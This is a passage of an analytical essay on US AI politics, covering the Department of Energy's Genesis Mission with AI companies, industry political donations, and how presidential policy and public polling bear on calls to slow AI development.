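The publicity that makes voters worry about AI also persuades governments that it is worth having. One example is the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to use AI in science. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to work on it with the Department of Energy, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). Nextgov's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that they would join the national laboratories in building an American Science and Security Platform.

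The department linked the agreements to Trump's AI Action Plan, which it described as a directive to remove barriers to innovation and reduce dependence on foreign adversaries. The department also invited ideas for "transformational" AI models and for AI in national security. So a programme for scientific discovery also gave the government a reason to help develop stronger models and brought developers into regular contact with officials.

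The programme has probably had little effect on the pace of frontier AI so far, because the companies had already planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and the platform is meant for science. It could matter more if the laboratories gave developers experimental data they couldn't get elsewhere, or if officials who depended on the companies' models became less willing to slow the companies down. Chatbots alone don't explain the programme, since the government had long supported scientific computing and already saw AI as part of its rivalry with China.

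Companies have also spent heavily to influence AI rules. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it started in August 2025. It supported candidates from both parties. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a further $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

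Chow reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI struggled to turn this spending into election victories. The industry has had more success with the president. On the day he signed the accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres rapidly and said that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities". There is no proof that donations influenced him. He had wanted to remove barriers to AI from the start of his term, so donors may have chosen him because he already agreed with them.

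Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage, which gives him a reason to resist one whatever voters think of AI companies. About eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. But a president can speed up development by executive order, whereas voters who want it slower need Congress to pass a law that the president is willing to sign.
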